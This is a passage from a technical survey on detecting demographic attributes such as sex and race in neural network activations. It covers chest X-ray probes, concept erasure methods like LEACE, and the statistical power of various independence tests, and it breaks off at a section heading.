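Cajas and colleagues recommend leaving out the first three detectors when interpreting the X-ray results. For race on CheXpert, this reduces the number of detectors that agree from six or seven out of 13 to three or four out of ten. On MIMIC-CXR, the number falls from five to two or three. The adjusted counts still include the frequency detector, which checks whether a few dimensions carry most of the signal, although the X-ray vectors all have at least 512 dimensions.

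The clustering detector provides the best remaining evidence. It divides the images into clusters and checks whether the groups are unevenly distributed among them. In the synthetic benchmark, it produced no false detections with 128 dimensions, and it detected the shift in every run once the stated shift reached 0.8. Every synthetic shift was a difference in means, which a linear probe can use, so the detector's positive results on race don't imply a nonlinear encoding. It also missed all three CelebA comparisons, where the probe succeeded, so the two methods can disagree even when an attribute is linearly readable.

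On each of the 11 combinations, every detector except the probe gave the same answer for sex, age and race, so these detectors' flags for race contain almost no information specific to race. Cajas and colleagues attribute the identical results for age and race to yes/no thresholds that hide differences in strength.

The main remaining evidence is the probe's failure, which small group sizes could explain. On MIMIC-CXR, the researchers compared White patients with everyone else. They marked the race results within each diagnosis as unreliable because fewer than 20 images came from the smaller group. For lung opacity, that would be fewer than 20 of 252 images. If the proportion is similar in the full set of 1,273 images, fewer than about 100 show non-White patients. With so few examples, a probe with hundreds of weights could easily miss a linear difference.

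The probe also missed sex in some small samples. On CheXpert, it detected sex among patients with lung opacity (827 images), pleural effusion (730) and support devices (933), but not among those with atelectasis (266) or no finding (259). Sample size alone does not explain these misses, because on MIMIC-CXR the probe detected sex in all five diagnosis groups with between 239 and 545 images. The network is unlikely to encode sex nonlinearly only in certain diagnosis groups, so a negative probe result can depend on the data set as much as on the form of the encoding.

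One could test the claim directly by training a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same patients and comparing them on other patients, with confidence intervals for both. If the nonlinear probe did clearly better, there would be at least some information about race that the linear probe could not recover. A per-dimension scan with distance correlation would then show whether single dimensions differ between racial groups in spread or shape, which the default Mann-Whitney test can miss.

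## Can an attribute remain after every linear correlation is removed?

An attribute can remain after every linear correlation is removed. Concept erasure aims to edit activations so that nobody can read an attribute from them. The best-understood methods set every dimension's correlation with the attribute to zero, but nonlinear classifiers can often still recover it. These methods therefore show what a maximum test based on Pearson's correlation can miss.

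### Early attempts

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers together with an adversary. The adversary was a second classifier that tried to predict the writer's demographic attributes from the main network's activations, while the main network learned to prevent it. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance. A new classifier trained afterwards on the same activations did substantially better, which showed that they still contained demographic information.

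Other researchers tried to remove gender information from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. They found a direction that separates masculine from feminine words and removed each word's component along it. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that much of the gender information could still be recovered from how supposedly neutral words were arranged relative to one another.

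Nonlinear erasure had a similar problem. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) extended linear erasure with kernels, which in effect replace the activations with a large set of nonlinear features. This stopped the nonlinear classifiers they had targeted, but not others. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain that linear erasure among such features only stops classifiers that are linear in those features.

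### How LEACE sets every correlation to zero

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest linear edit that gives every group the same mean activations. For a yes/no attribute such as sex, it has three steps:

1. Whiten the activations. This means subtracting the overall mean, then rescaling and mixing the dimensions until they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.
2. Find the direction from the men's mean to the women's mean, and remove every patient's component along it.
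3. Undo the whitening, which returns the activations to their original scales.

As a formula, the edited vector is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall mean, W whitens, P projects onto the direction found in step 2, and W⁺ reverses the whitening.

The table applies these steps to two women and two men in a layer with two dimensions. The dimensions are uncorrelated and the first has twice the standard deviation of the second, so halving the first whitens them up to a common scale factor, which doesn't affect the result. The women's mean is then (2.5, 2.5) and the men's is (−2.5, −2.5). Removing the component along that diagonal subtracts the average of a patient's two values from each value.

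| Patient | Original | Whitened | Projected | Whitening undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | (12, −1) | (6, −1) | (3.5, −3.5) | (7, −3.5) |
| Woman 2 | (−2, 6) | (−1, 6) | (−3.5, 3.5) | (−7, 3.5) |
| Man 1 | (−4, −3) | (−2, −3) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| Man 2 | (−6, −2) | (−3, −2) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5) |

Each dimension starts with a correlation of 0.71 with sex. After the removal, women and men both average zero in each dimension, so both correlations are exactly zero. But in the first dimension the women's values are 7 and −7 and the men's are 1 and −1, so the absolute values still distinguish women from men.

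Whitening makes the edit smaller. In this example, LEACE moves each patient by a squared distance of 31.25. Without whitening, removing the component along the line between the original group means would also equalise the means, but it would move patients by an average squared distance of 42.5.

If an auditor runs a Pearson-based maximum test on the data used to fit LEACE, the largest correlation is zero. Every shuffled maximum is at least that large, so the p-value is 1 no matter how much information about sex remains. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about linear probes, which by construction score an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. These results confirm that the software worked but are not evidence that the attribute is gone.

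The guarantee is only approximate on new patients, because LEACE removes the difference between estimated means. Suppose an engineer fits it on 5,000 women and 5,000 men, in a layer of 768 independent dimensions that strongly encodes sex. Errors in the estimated means leave a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations in a typical dimension. A Pearson-based maximum test would reject the null hypothesis about 97 per cent of the time on another 10,000 patients, but only about 10 per cent of the time on 1,000. The result would depend mostly on the two sample sizes and would not show whether nonlinear information remains.

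### What nonlinear classifiers recover

*LEACE* reports that, after erasure, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance from the language model BERT's activations on short biographies. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. Logistic regression is a linear classifier, however, and a nonlinear one might still predict gender from the same activations.

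*Erasing the Wrong Thing* ran that test on CelebA photographs with four image networks and 85 pairs of facial attributes. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the one to erase. On new faces, a linear classifier reached an average AUC of 0.538 to 0.554 for the erased attribute, depending on the image network, while a small neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903.

The paper also reports an attempt to erase the presence of a chest tube from the activations of the radiology network RAD-DINO, using 19,237 X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The next table gives AUCs before and after erasure. "Best" means the better of logistic regression and a small neural network, chosen on separate validation data. The earlier figures for CLIP and MAE are based on the share of the classifiers' advantage over guessing that remained after erasure.

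| Network and erased attribute | Images compared | Classifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, facial attributes | Same task label | Best | about 0.92 | 0.90 |
| MAE, facial attributes | Same task label | Best | about 0.89 | 0.86 |
| RAD-DINO, chest tube | All | Best | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| RAD-DINO, chest tube | Same diagnosis | Best | 0.870 | 0.771 |
| RAD-DINO, chest tube | Same diagnosis | Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 |

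The chest-tube result for all images is weak evidence on its own. Tubes treat collapsed lungs, and predicting a tube from that diagnosis alone gives an AUC of 0.886, so a classifier could reach 0.804 just by recognising the condition. Comparing images with the same diagnosis rules this out, and the AUC is still 0.771. The last row shows that some of the remaining information is linear. LEACE leaves it in place because it equalises means across all patients, not within each diagnosis.

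The results on faces show that real activations can be far from jointly normal with the same covariance matrix in both groups. If they had that distribution, LEACE would remove all information about the attribute, but a neural network still reaches 0.9 afterwards. The power calculations for evenly spread signals assumed that distribution, so they describe only the part of the dependence that LEACE removes.

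Equalising the means can make an attribute easier to detect. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) tested a simpler edit that shifts activations in the language model Qwen2.5-7B by the difference between the toxic and non-toxic means. New classifiers then identified toxic prompts with 99.2 per cent accuracy, up from 86.8 per cent on the unedited activations. This is probably because the model normalises its activations at this point, which confines them to a particular surface, and the shift moves the edited ones off it.

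### Is the residue in single dimensions or only in combinations?

After erasure, the groups in the four-patient worked example differ in spread. A maximum test that uses distance correlation can detect such differences in the spread or shape of single dimensions. With 2,000 patients and 4,096 independent dimensions, the test would detect the difference about half the time if one dimension's standard deviation were about a third larger in women than in men.

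A maximum marginal correlation test cannot detect remaining dependence that appears only when coordinates are considered jointly, such as an XOR of two coordinates, however large the sample. Such dependence cannot occur in the two-dimensional example, because removing one direction leaves all the patients on a single line, and at least one coordinate shows a patient's position on that line. It can occur in three or more dimensions. If the only dependence before erasure is an XOR, the group means are already equal and LEACE changes nothing.

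None of these erasure experiments separates the two kinds, because a neural network can use both. The closest evidence comes from another edit that Simai and colleagues tested on Qwen, which matches both the means and the covariances of toxic and non-toxic prompts. This removes differences in the spread of single dimensions and in the correlations between pairs. Classifiers still identified toxic prompts with 71.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They must have used the shapes of single dimensions' distributions or more complicated combinations of dimensions. They may have detected mostly subject matter, since a prompt's topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4 per cent accuracy.

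A direct measurement would not be difficult. The analyst would fit LEACE on one set of patients, apply it to others, and take equal numbers of women and men from those. The analyst would then train the same kind of neural network on three versions of the erased activations, and test each on held-out patients prepared in the same way:

- **Unchanged.** The AUC shows how much information about sex remains in total.
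- **Links broken.** Within each sex, shuffle each dimension separately among the patients. Every dimension keeps its own distribution in women and in men, but the relationships between dimensions within each sex disappear.
- **Single dimensions matched.** Within each sex, replace each activation with its rank in that dimension. Every dimension then has the same distribution in women and men, so the network can succeed only by using joint residue.

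If the AUC stayed near 0.9 with matched dimensions, a maximum test could miss most of what erasure leaves behind. If it fell to 0.5, the remaining information that the network can use would lie in single dimensions, and a scan with distance correlation might find it. The second and third AUCs need not add up to the first in any simple way. Breaking the links between dimensions can raise the AUC, because small differences add up faster across independent dimensions than across dimensions that share noise.

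The analyst should also run the distance-correlation scan on the new patients. Subtracting each sex's mean from each dimension first would keep errors in the fitted eraser from being counted as remaining dependence on sex, but it would make the test slightly conservative.

### Erasing nonlinear information

Recent methods are designed to make the whole distribution of activations the same in every group. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, search for a projection that minimises a kernel measure of the distance between the groups' distributions. They get better results by running LEACE first, because their method alone performs poorly on strong linear signals.

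Akbari and colleagues train a network, Obliviator, to re-encode the activations while reducing the Hilbert-Schmidt criterion between its output and the attribute. On BERT, they found that the best earlier methods left nonlinear classifiers 8 to 14 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the larger group. Simai and colleagues also use this criterion but add a decoder that has to rebuild the original activations from the edited ones and the attribute label. Because the decoder gets the attribute from the label, the edited activations only need to keep everything else.

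The table compares their results for gender in BERT's activations for biographies. Always guessing the larger group is right about 54 per cent of the time. The data splits and classifiers differ slightly between studies, and the Obliviator row comes from the comparison by Simai and colleagues.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE and density matching, 150 of 768 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
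| LEACE and density matching, 50 of 768 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator | about 56% | 56% to 61% |
| Autoencoder with decoder | 54.7% | 72.3% |

LEACE removes a single direction for a yes/no attribute, but the density-matching projection had to discard 618 dimensions to bring accuracy at predicting gender down to 55.9 per cent. This suggests that the nonlinear information was widely spread.

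Accuracy near the guessing rate still doesn't establish independence. Simai and colleagues also erased race, inferred from dialect, from BERT's activations for tweets. On one of their two data sets, three further types of classifier came within one percentage point of the guessing rate. The researchers also ran a whole-vector permutation test at the 5 per cent level on 20 separate samples. It rejected independence in none of the samples of 1,000 tweets, 4 of the samples of 2,000 and 10 of the samples of 5,000. Chance would produce about one rejection in 20, so some dependence on race had survived, although detecting it took thousands of tweets.

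### Limits on perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much information can survive when an attribute is removed completely. The limit is H(X | A), the uncertainty that remains about the activations X once the attribute A is known. Suppose a layer produces four equally likely activation vectors, two only for women and two only for men. Each vector carries two bits of information, one of which is sex. An eraser can map one of the women's vectors and one of the men's to the same output, and the other two to a second output. The output reveals nothing about sex but keeps the other bit.

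This works because the two women's vectors have the same probabilities as the two men's. If the men's vectors had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, perfect erasure would still be possible, but the eraser would have to assign some outputs at random and lose more information. The theory assumes a finite list of possible vectors with known probabilities. For real activations, the distributions must be estimated from samples, so the guarantee becomes approximate.

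*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless the process that generated the activations is known in detail. In the worst case, activations could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and no feasible classifier or test of dependence could detect it.

Even perfect erasure can leave an attribute readable to someone who knows the diagnosis. In the New Zealand X-rays, 88 per cent of the images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without one. Suppose the erased activations are independent of tubes but still help to detect collapsed lungs. If they were also independent of tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube group's activations would differ overall because more of its images show collapsed lungs, which contradicts the first assumption. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*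 proves that this conflict arises whenever the task and the attribute are associated. An engineer who wants to keep the diagnosis readable therefore has to choose between independence across all patients and independence within each diagnosis, and an auditor has to test the one the engineer chose.

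## Which tests catch what the maximum test misses, and at what cost?

After linear erasure, an attribute may remain only in combinations of dimensions, where neither the maximum test nor the sum test can detect it. Other tests can, but they need more patients, more computation or a good guess about where to look.

### Combining the maximum and the sum

An auditor rarely knows in advance whether an attribute affects few dimensions or many. A combined test runs both the maximum test and the sum test and joins their p-values. *Rank-based Maxsum test for high dimensional regression coefficient* does this with the Cauchy combination, which turns each p-value into a number that is very large when the p-value is close to zero, averages the two numbers and converts the average back:

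T = ½ tan(π(½ − p_sum)) + ½ tan(π(½ − p_max)), combined p-value = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

When Shen and Dong compared pancreatic cancer patients with everyone else, the p-value was 0.01 for the average test and 0.07 for the shuffled maximum test, which combine to 0.018. But a p-value close to 1 can make the combined p-value much larger. For pancreatic and colorectal cancer, the two p-values were 0.99 and 0.06, which combine to 0.98. Doubling the smaller p-value to correct for running two tests gives 0.12.

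The formula relies on the paper's theorem that the maximum and the sum become independent in large samples if the predictors are unrelated to the response and only weakly correlated with one another. This is plausible because the maximum comes from one term, which contributes very little to a sum of thousands. Hidden dimensions may be too strongly correlated for the theorem to apply. An auditor can avoid assuming weak correlation by shuffling the labels repeatedly, computing both p-values each time, and comparing the smaller p-value from the real labels with the smaller one from each shuffle.

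The paper's simulations used 100 observations of 200 predictors and kept the total size of the coefficients fixed while spreading it over more and more predictors. Used separately, the maximum tests had more power when few predictors carried the signal, and the sum tests had more when many did. The Cauchy combination of a rank-based sum test and a rank-based maximum test kept high power throughout, even with heavy-tailed errors. Its false positive rate was between 5.1 and 7.1 per cent instead of the intended 5, mainly because the rank-based sum test rejects slightly too often.

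Combining the tests reduces power only slightly. For example, an auditor with 1,000 patients could run each test at the 2.5 per cent significance level. If one of 4,096 dimensions differs by d = 0.3, its chance of passing the maximum test's cut-off falls from about 65 per cent, when that test is used alone, to 59 per cent. If the attribute is evenly spread with D = 2, the sum test still detects it almost every time.

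The paper also evaluates a maximum test that first multiplies the predictors by an estimate of their inverse covariance matrix, which can cancel shared noise. It was among the best tests when neighbouring predictors were positively correlated but had opposite relationships with the response. It was weak throughout the main simulation, which the paper attributes to errors in estimating the matrix. The estimate also assumed that only predictors close together in the list are correlated, and hidden dimensions have no such order.

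### Whole-vector tests in a large layer

Combined tests still examine one dimension at a time, so they miss XOR. Whole-vector distance correlation detected XOR in all of Shen and Dong's simulations, but the simulated vectors had only two dimensions.

*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) shows that kernel tests lose power as irrelevant dimensions are added. The error in estimating the kernel measure doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, p, but the measure itself shrinks. With the usual settings, it shrinks in proportion to 1/p for a difference in one dimension's mean and 1/p² for a difference in its variance. In the paper's simulations, distance correlation also lost power as p grew.

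Suppose two binary dimensions encode sex by XOR and the rest are independent coin tosses. On those two dimensions alone, patients of opposite sex are 1 apart and patients of the same sex average 0.71 apart. Across 4,096 dimensions, two patients are typically about 45 apart, and the average distances for opposite-sex and same-sex pairs differ by only 0.0000013.

The next table gives the approximate number of patients needed to detect the XOR pair half the time. The bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel sets how quickly its similarity score falls with distance, and is usually the median distance between patients.

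| Dimensions | Distance correlation | Gaussian kernel, usual bandwidth | Gaussian kernel, best bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,600 | 2,300 | 290 |
| 500 | 52,000 | 26,000 | 1,400 |
| 4,096 | 1.2 million | 610,000 | 12,000 |

For 4,096 dimensions, the best bandwidth is about a ninth of the usual one. A narrower bandwidth gives more weight to combinations of dimensions, but the test then needs about 57 per cent more patients to detect a difference in means spread over the layer. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of difference to expect can try several bandwidths and take the largest standardised result, using the same shuffles for all of them.

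Zhu and Shao (2019) prove a general version of this failure in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*. They keep the number of observations fixed and let the number of dimensions grow. If two groups have the same means and variances and differ in only a few covariances, the power of the permutation tests they study, including distance and Gaussian kernel tests, falls to the false positive rate or below. An XOR pair among noise dimensions meets this condition.

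Whole-vector tests can also miss differences that appear in single dimensions. In simulations with 500 dimensions and groups of 70 and 30, some dimensions had the same mean and variance in both groups but different shapes. Only a sum test, which adds up the absolute differences in each dimension, gained power as more dimensions differed. In a large layer, a whole-vector test based on straight-line distance can therefore detect less than a sum test, even though it can in principle detect any difference.

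The number of patients needed to restore the lost power depends on the kind of difference to be detected. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) shows that kernel tests with the usual bandwidth detect only differences in means and total variance if the sample grows more slowly than √p, where p is the number of dimensions. If it grows more slowly than p^(3/2), they mainly detect differences in means and covariances. For 4,096 dimensions, √p is 64 and p^(3/2) is about 262,000, but the theorem describes growth rates and doesn't give exact thresholds.

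*A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (Chakraborty, 2019) offers a compromise, with measures that compare the distributions of small groups of coordinates. Their computing time grows linearly with the number of dimensions. The number of pairs grows much faster, so these groups cannot cover every pair, and the measures would miss an XOR pair split between two groups.

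### A classifier as a test

A trained classifier can look for the informative combinations itself. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the patients into two halves, keeping all of a patient's scans in the same half.
2. Train a linear or nonlinear probe on the first half to predict the attribute.
3. Measure its accuracy on the second half.
4. Shuffle the labels many times to learn how accurate it would be by chance, and compute the p-value as for the maximum test.

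With 1,000 held-out patients, half of them women, a probe accuracy of about 52.6 per cent is significant at the 5 per cent level. A probe can therefore provide significant evidence of dependence even if it predicts a patient's sex barely better than chance.

*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) describes two ways to do step 4. The analyst can shuffle only the held-out labels and keep the trained classifier, or shuffle all the labels and retrain each time. The paper argues for retraining because it tests whether any classifier could be learned, but predicts that the difference will be small. For a test of joint independence, shuffling only the held-out labels is also valid and takes less compute, because the held-out patients did not influence the classifier. Cross-validation requires retraining because it uses every patient for training at some point.

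Splitting the sample reduces a test's power. In simulations with ten-dimensional data, *A Permutation-Free Kernel Independence Test* (2022) found that a sample-splitting kernel test, which needs no permutations, had about 70 per cent of the power of the ordinary permutation version. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) proposes a way to learn a kernel and run the test on the same data.

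The next table shows the total number of patients required for 80 per cent power in the two layers from the power calculations. The probe is linear, and its weights are the mean differences in the training half.

| Layer | Maximum test | Sum test | Linear probe on held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 dimensions differ by d = 0.031 | about 4,200 | about 230 | about 410 |
| One dimension differs by d = 0.3 | about 1,200 | about 10,200 | about 18,000 |

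This probe behaves like a sum test but needs nearly twice as many patients. It does badly when only one dimension is informative, because it also gives weight to the 4,095 dimensions of noise. A probe restricted to a few dimensions would do better in that case.

### Why a failed classifier is weak evidence

A classifier that does no better than chance may have had too little data. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (2023) cites proofs that kernel classifiers need more than the order of p² samples to learn the XOR of two coordinates among p. For 4,096 dimensions, p² is about 17 million. A kernel test with the best bandwidth would need about 12,000 patients, so detecting a dependence can take far less data than learning to predict from it.

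Neural networks can do better than kernel classifiers because training can concentrate their weights on the informative coordinates. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves that ordinary gradient training can learn XOR with a sample size of nearly the smallest possible order. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) proves that a sample size proportional to p is enough for networks whose units square their input. Both results assume idealised data and carefully chosen training settings. An audit with 2,000 patients has 1,000 for training, well below 4,096, so a neural network could easily fail to learn an XOR that determines sex exactly.

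*Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) describes classifier tests as essentially a special case of tests that learn a kernel, and reports that more general learned kernels tend to work better. Like classifiers, learned kernels fit noise when trained on too few samples. To interpret a negative result, an auditor should add an artificial XOR of known strength to the real activations and check whether the same procedure detects it.

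### Random and learned projections

Every dependence shows up in some projection, but random projections are a poor way to find it. In a layer of independent dimensions with equal spread, 4,096 random projections behave much like randomly rotated axes, so a test on them can miss a difference that is present in one original dimension.

Averaging over more projections doesn't solve this. The straight-line distance between two patients' activation vectors is proportional to their average distance over all one-dimensional projections. The distance covariance between the whole vector and sex therefore averages over every direction, and very few directions give much weight to both members of an XOR pair.

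A learned projection can be much better. The analyst trains a linear probe on half the patients, computes its score for the rest and applies distance correlation to that score. This also detects differences in the spread or shape of the score, which accuracy at a fixed threshold might miss. The test still works only if the probe finds a useful direction, and training with a convex loss does not favor the one that reveals XOR.

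The analyst computes principal components without using the attribute, so they don't require a data split. They can separate the attribute A from the shared noise U in a cancelling pair such as X₁ = A + U and X₂ = U. But if every dimension has been rescaled to the same variance, the informative direction has the lowest variance, and estimating it among 4,096 dimensions requires more than 4,096 patients.

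### Testing every pair

Testing all 8.4 million pairs in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, instead of each dimension alone, raises the 5 per cent cut-off only from about 4.4 to about 5.8 standard errors. Detecting a given correlation then takes about 1.8 times as many patients, which is worth it if the attribute shows up only when two dimensions are considered together.

In the XOR example, the analyst subtracts the mean from each dimension and multiplies the two results. The product is positive for every man and negative for every woman, so about 34 patients are enough to pass the cut-off. The example with normally distributed activations and correlations of 0.6 and −0.6 requires roughly 130 patients.

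Computing time depends on the measure. A scan of products amounts to comparing women's and men's covariance matrices, and even 1,000 shuffles take only minutes on a fast computer, but the scan finds only pairs whose covariance differs. Distance correlation on each pair would detect any two-way dependence, but at the speed quoted earlier for single dimensions, one pass over 2,000 patients would take about two days before any shuffling.

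A regression of sex on X₁, X₂ and their product covers more cases than the product alone. It detects single informative dimensions and XOR. It also detects cancelling pairs, because it can subtract X₂ from X₁.

### Why high-order parity stays out of reach

Suppose sex is the parity of ten binary dimensions among 4,096. About 105 patients would be enough to make it unlikely that any other set of ten would match perfectly by chance. But there are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ sets, so a computer testing a trillion a second would need 11 billion years to check them all.

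Training a neural network doesn't easily avoid this problem. *Approximate is Good Enough* (2020) notes that p fair, independent bits have 2ᵖ parity functions, any two of which are uncorrelated. Finding nine of the ten relevant dimensions therefore gives no indication that a network is close. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) cites a guarantee for learning the parity of k coordinates that requires on the order of p^(k+1) samples. For three coordinates among 4,096, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ patients, compared with about 3 billion for distance correlation on the same encoding.

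If the dimensions are binary and the labels contain no errors, the analyst can find an exact parity more quickly by writing one equation per patient and solving the equations modulo 2, which takes slightly more than 4,096 patients. A small share of wrong labels breaks this method, and real activations are seldom binary.

### Screening conditional on other dimensions

Conditional screening looks for dimensions that become informative once others are taken into account. Barut, Fan and Verhasselt (2012), in *Conditional Sure Independence Screening*, simulated 2,000 predictors with correlations of 0.5 and only 100 observations. The response was

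Y = 3X₁ + 3X₂ + 3X₃ + 3X₄ + 3X₅ − 7.5X₆ + error.

Like X₄ in Fan and Lv's example, X₆ has the largest coefficient but no marginal correlation with Y. Across 10,000 simulations, it stood out clearly once the researchers included the first five predictors in the regression. In the population, its correlation with Y is −0.99 after adjustment for those five.

Conditioning can help even if the chosen predictors are irrelevant. When Barut and colleagues conditioned on five random predictors with zero coefficients, X₆ again became much easier to detect, with a population correlation with Y of about −0.55. The five predictors share a source of variation with the other predictors, and adjusting for them removes part of it.

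In an audit, it is natural to condition on the dimensions that the maximum test flags. The analyst should select them on one set of patients and run the conditional test on another, because otherwise the p-value doesn't account for the selection. Repeating the process can find more dimensions, but Xia and Li (2018), in *Copula-based Partial Correlation Screening*, object that iterative screening requires heavy computation and lacks theoretical guarantees. They propose a partial correlation that is robust to outliers in both the response and the predictors.

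This approach fails if the first scan finds nothing, which is likely with the cancelling pair when the shared noise is large. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), a method for explaining model predictions, suggests another starting point. It measures what each input feature adds to a few features that depend strongly on it. An auditor could likewise adjust each hidden dimension for its closest neighbour, chosen without looking at sex. The noise makes X₁ and X₂ almost identical, so the auditor would match them, and the adjustment would reveal A with a few dozen patients. Conditioning on many neighbours at once is harder because estimates of conditional information become unreliable with small samples.

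Adjusting linearly for X₁ doesn't reveal XOR, because X₂ remains uncorrelated with sex. Fang and colleagues propose a nonlinear conditional measure that can detect such interactions, but caution that conditional screening is unstable when the conditioning set is poorly chosen. With XOR, a scan of single dimensions gives no reason to condition on X₁, and conditioning on every dimension in turn means testing every pair.

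### Comparison of the tests

The table is for 2,000 patients and 4,096 dimensions. An encoding counts as detected if the test has at least 80 per cent power. The cancelling pair is the one with a noise standard deviation of 30, rescaled like the other dimensions. "Parity" means the parity of ten binary dimensions.

| Test | One dimension, d = 0.3 | All dimensions, d = 0.031 | Cancelling pair | XOR pair | Parity |
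|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Detected: one large value | Detected with more data (4,200): every value is small | Detected with more data (24,000): shared noise | Missed: no single dimension differs | Missed: no single dimension differs |
| Maximum and sum combined | Detected: the maximum finds it | Detected: the sum finds it | Detected with more data (26,000): shared noise | Missed: no single dimension differs | Missed: no single dimension differs |
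| Whole-vector distance correlation | Detected with more data (10,000): diluted by noise | Detected: small differences add up | Detected with more data: diluted by noise | Detected with more data (over a million): diluted by noise | Missed in practice: signal far too small |
| Classifier on held-out patients | Detected with more data (18,000 for a simple linear probe): too many noisy weights | Detected: weights combine small differences | Detected with more data (over 8,200 for least squares): must learn to cancel the noise | Linear probe: missed. Nonlinear: detected with more data, if training succeeds | Missed in practice: no partial progress to learn from |
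| Regression on every pair | Detected: the pair includes it | Detected with more data: little signal in any pair | Detected: subtraction cancels the noise | Detected: the product reveals it | Missed: any nine dimensions are uninformative |
| Maximum after adjusting for closest neighbour | Detected: adjustment removes little | Detected with more data: every value is small | Detected: the neighbour removes the noise | Missed: adjusted correlation is still zero | Missed: adjusted correlation is still zero |

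## Does a dependent dimension mean that the model uses the attribute?

A hidden dimension can depend on sex even if the model's output does not. Later layers may not use the difference between women and men, or may cancel it out. The maximum test uses only activations, so it cannot show whether the difference affects the output.

### Colours and shapes

Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has to tell blue objects from orange ones, where each object is also either a cross or a circle. In one version, colour depends on one feature and shape on another, so the feature needed for colour contains no information about shape. In another, both tasks need both features but weight them differently. In a third, colour and shape are so strongly correlated that solving one task largely solves the other.

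For a numerical example with shared features, let C be +1 for blue and −1 for orange, and let S be +1 for crosses and −1 for circles, with the two independent and evenly split. Suppose X₁ = C + S and X₂ = C − S. The output layer computes X₁ + X₂ = 2C, which depends only on colour. A probe can identify every shape by computing X₁ − X₂ = 2S. Each dimension has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with shape, so a maximum test for shape would flag both, even though shape cancels out when the output layer adds them.

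Glocker and colleagues conclude that a network must encode an attribute to use it, but that encoding it doesn't prove use. A probe predicted race from their disease detector's activations with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80. As with sex, a probe did about as well on activations from a network trained only on everyday photographs, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79, even though that network cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis. A network with random weights still gave AUCs of 0.67 to 0.75.

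If the final layer computes a weighted sum, an auditor can check part of the question directly. The difference between women's and men's average scores is the same weighted sum of the differences between their mean activations. In the example, the differences between crosses and circles are 2 and −2, which cancel. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) warns that such cancellation can leave a small gap in outputs despite large group differences in the evidence behind them. A large gap doesn't prove misuse either, because a disease that is more common in men will raise men's average score, so the auditor should compare patients with the same diagnosis.

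### Encoding and use in chest X-rays

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding and use separately on 230,697 chest X-rays from 60,518 patients. They took activations from six image models that had not trained on these images. They considered 24 attributes, including sex, race, age and 20 other medical conditions, and 10 findings that a radiologist might report. For each combination of model, attribute and finding, they followed these steps:

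1. Train a linear classifier to detect the finding from the activations.
2. Predict each activation from the attribute by regression, and subtract the prediction.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and record how far its AUC falls.

| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Average fall in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
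| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read from the activations, but removing it barely changed the classifier's performance. The fall in performance after removing an attribute depended much more on how strongly the attribute and the finding were associated in the patients' records. The logarithm of the odds ratio, which measures this association, explained 51 per cent of the variation in the falls. Among the yes/no attributes, encoding strength explained only another 0.6 percentage points. A large value in a maximum test is therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier needs the attribute.

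The original classifiers may still have used sex or race despite these results. Each new classifier could use correlated information in place of what was lost, so a small fall shows only that the attribute wasn't necessary.

AUC also barely changes when a model uses an attribute to shift all of a group's scores. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.87 and a false positive rate of 20 per cent, with bell-shaped scores and equal disease rates in all groups. If it adds 0.3 standard deviations to the scores of a group that makes up a fifth of the patients, its overall AUC falls by only about 0.002, but the false positive rate in that group rises from 20 to 29 per cent.

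The same problem affects Kim and colleagues' main fairness result. They compared AUCs across four racial groups and found that removing race reduced the average gap between the best and worst group only from 0.071 to 0.070. Shifting all of one group's scores by the same amount leaves the AUC within that group unchanged, so race could still affect error rates at a fixed threshold.

### Do stronger encodings go with unequal errors?

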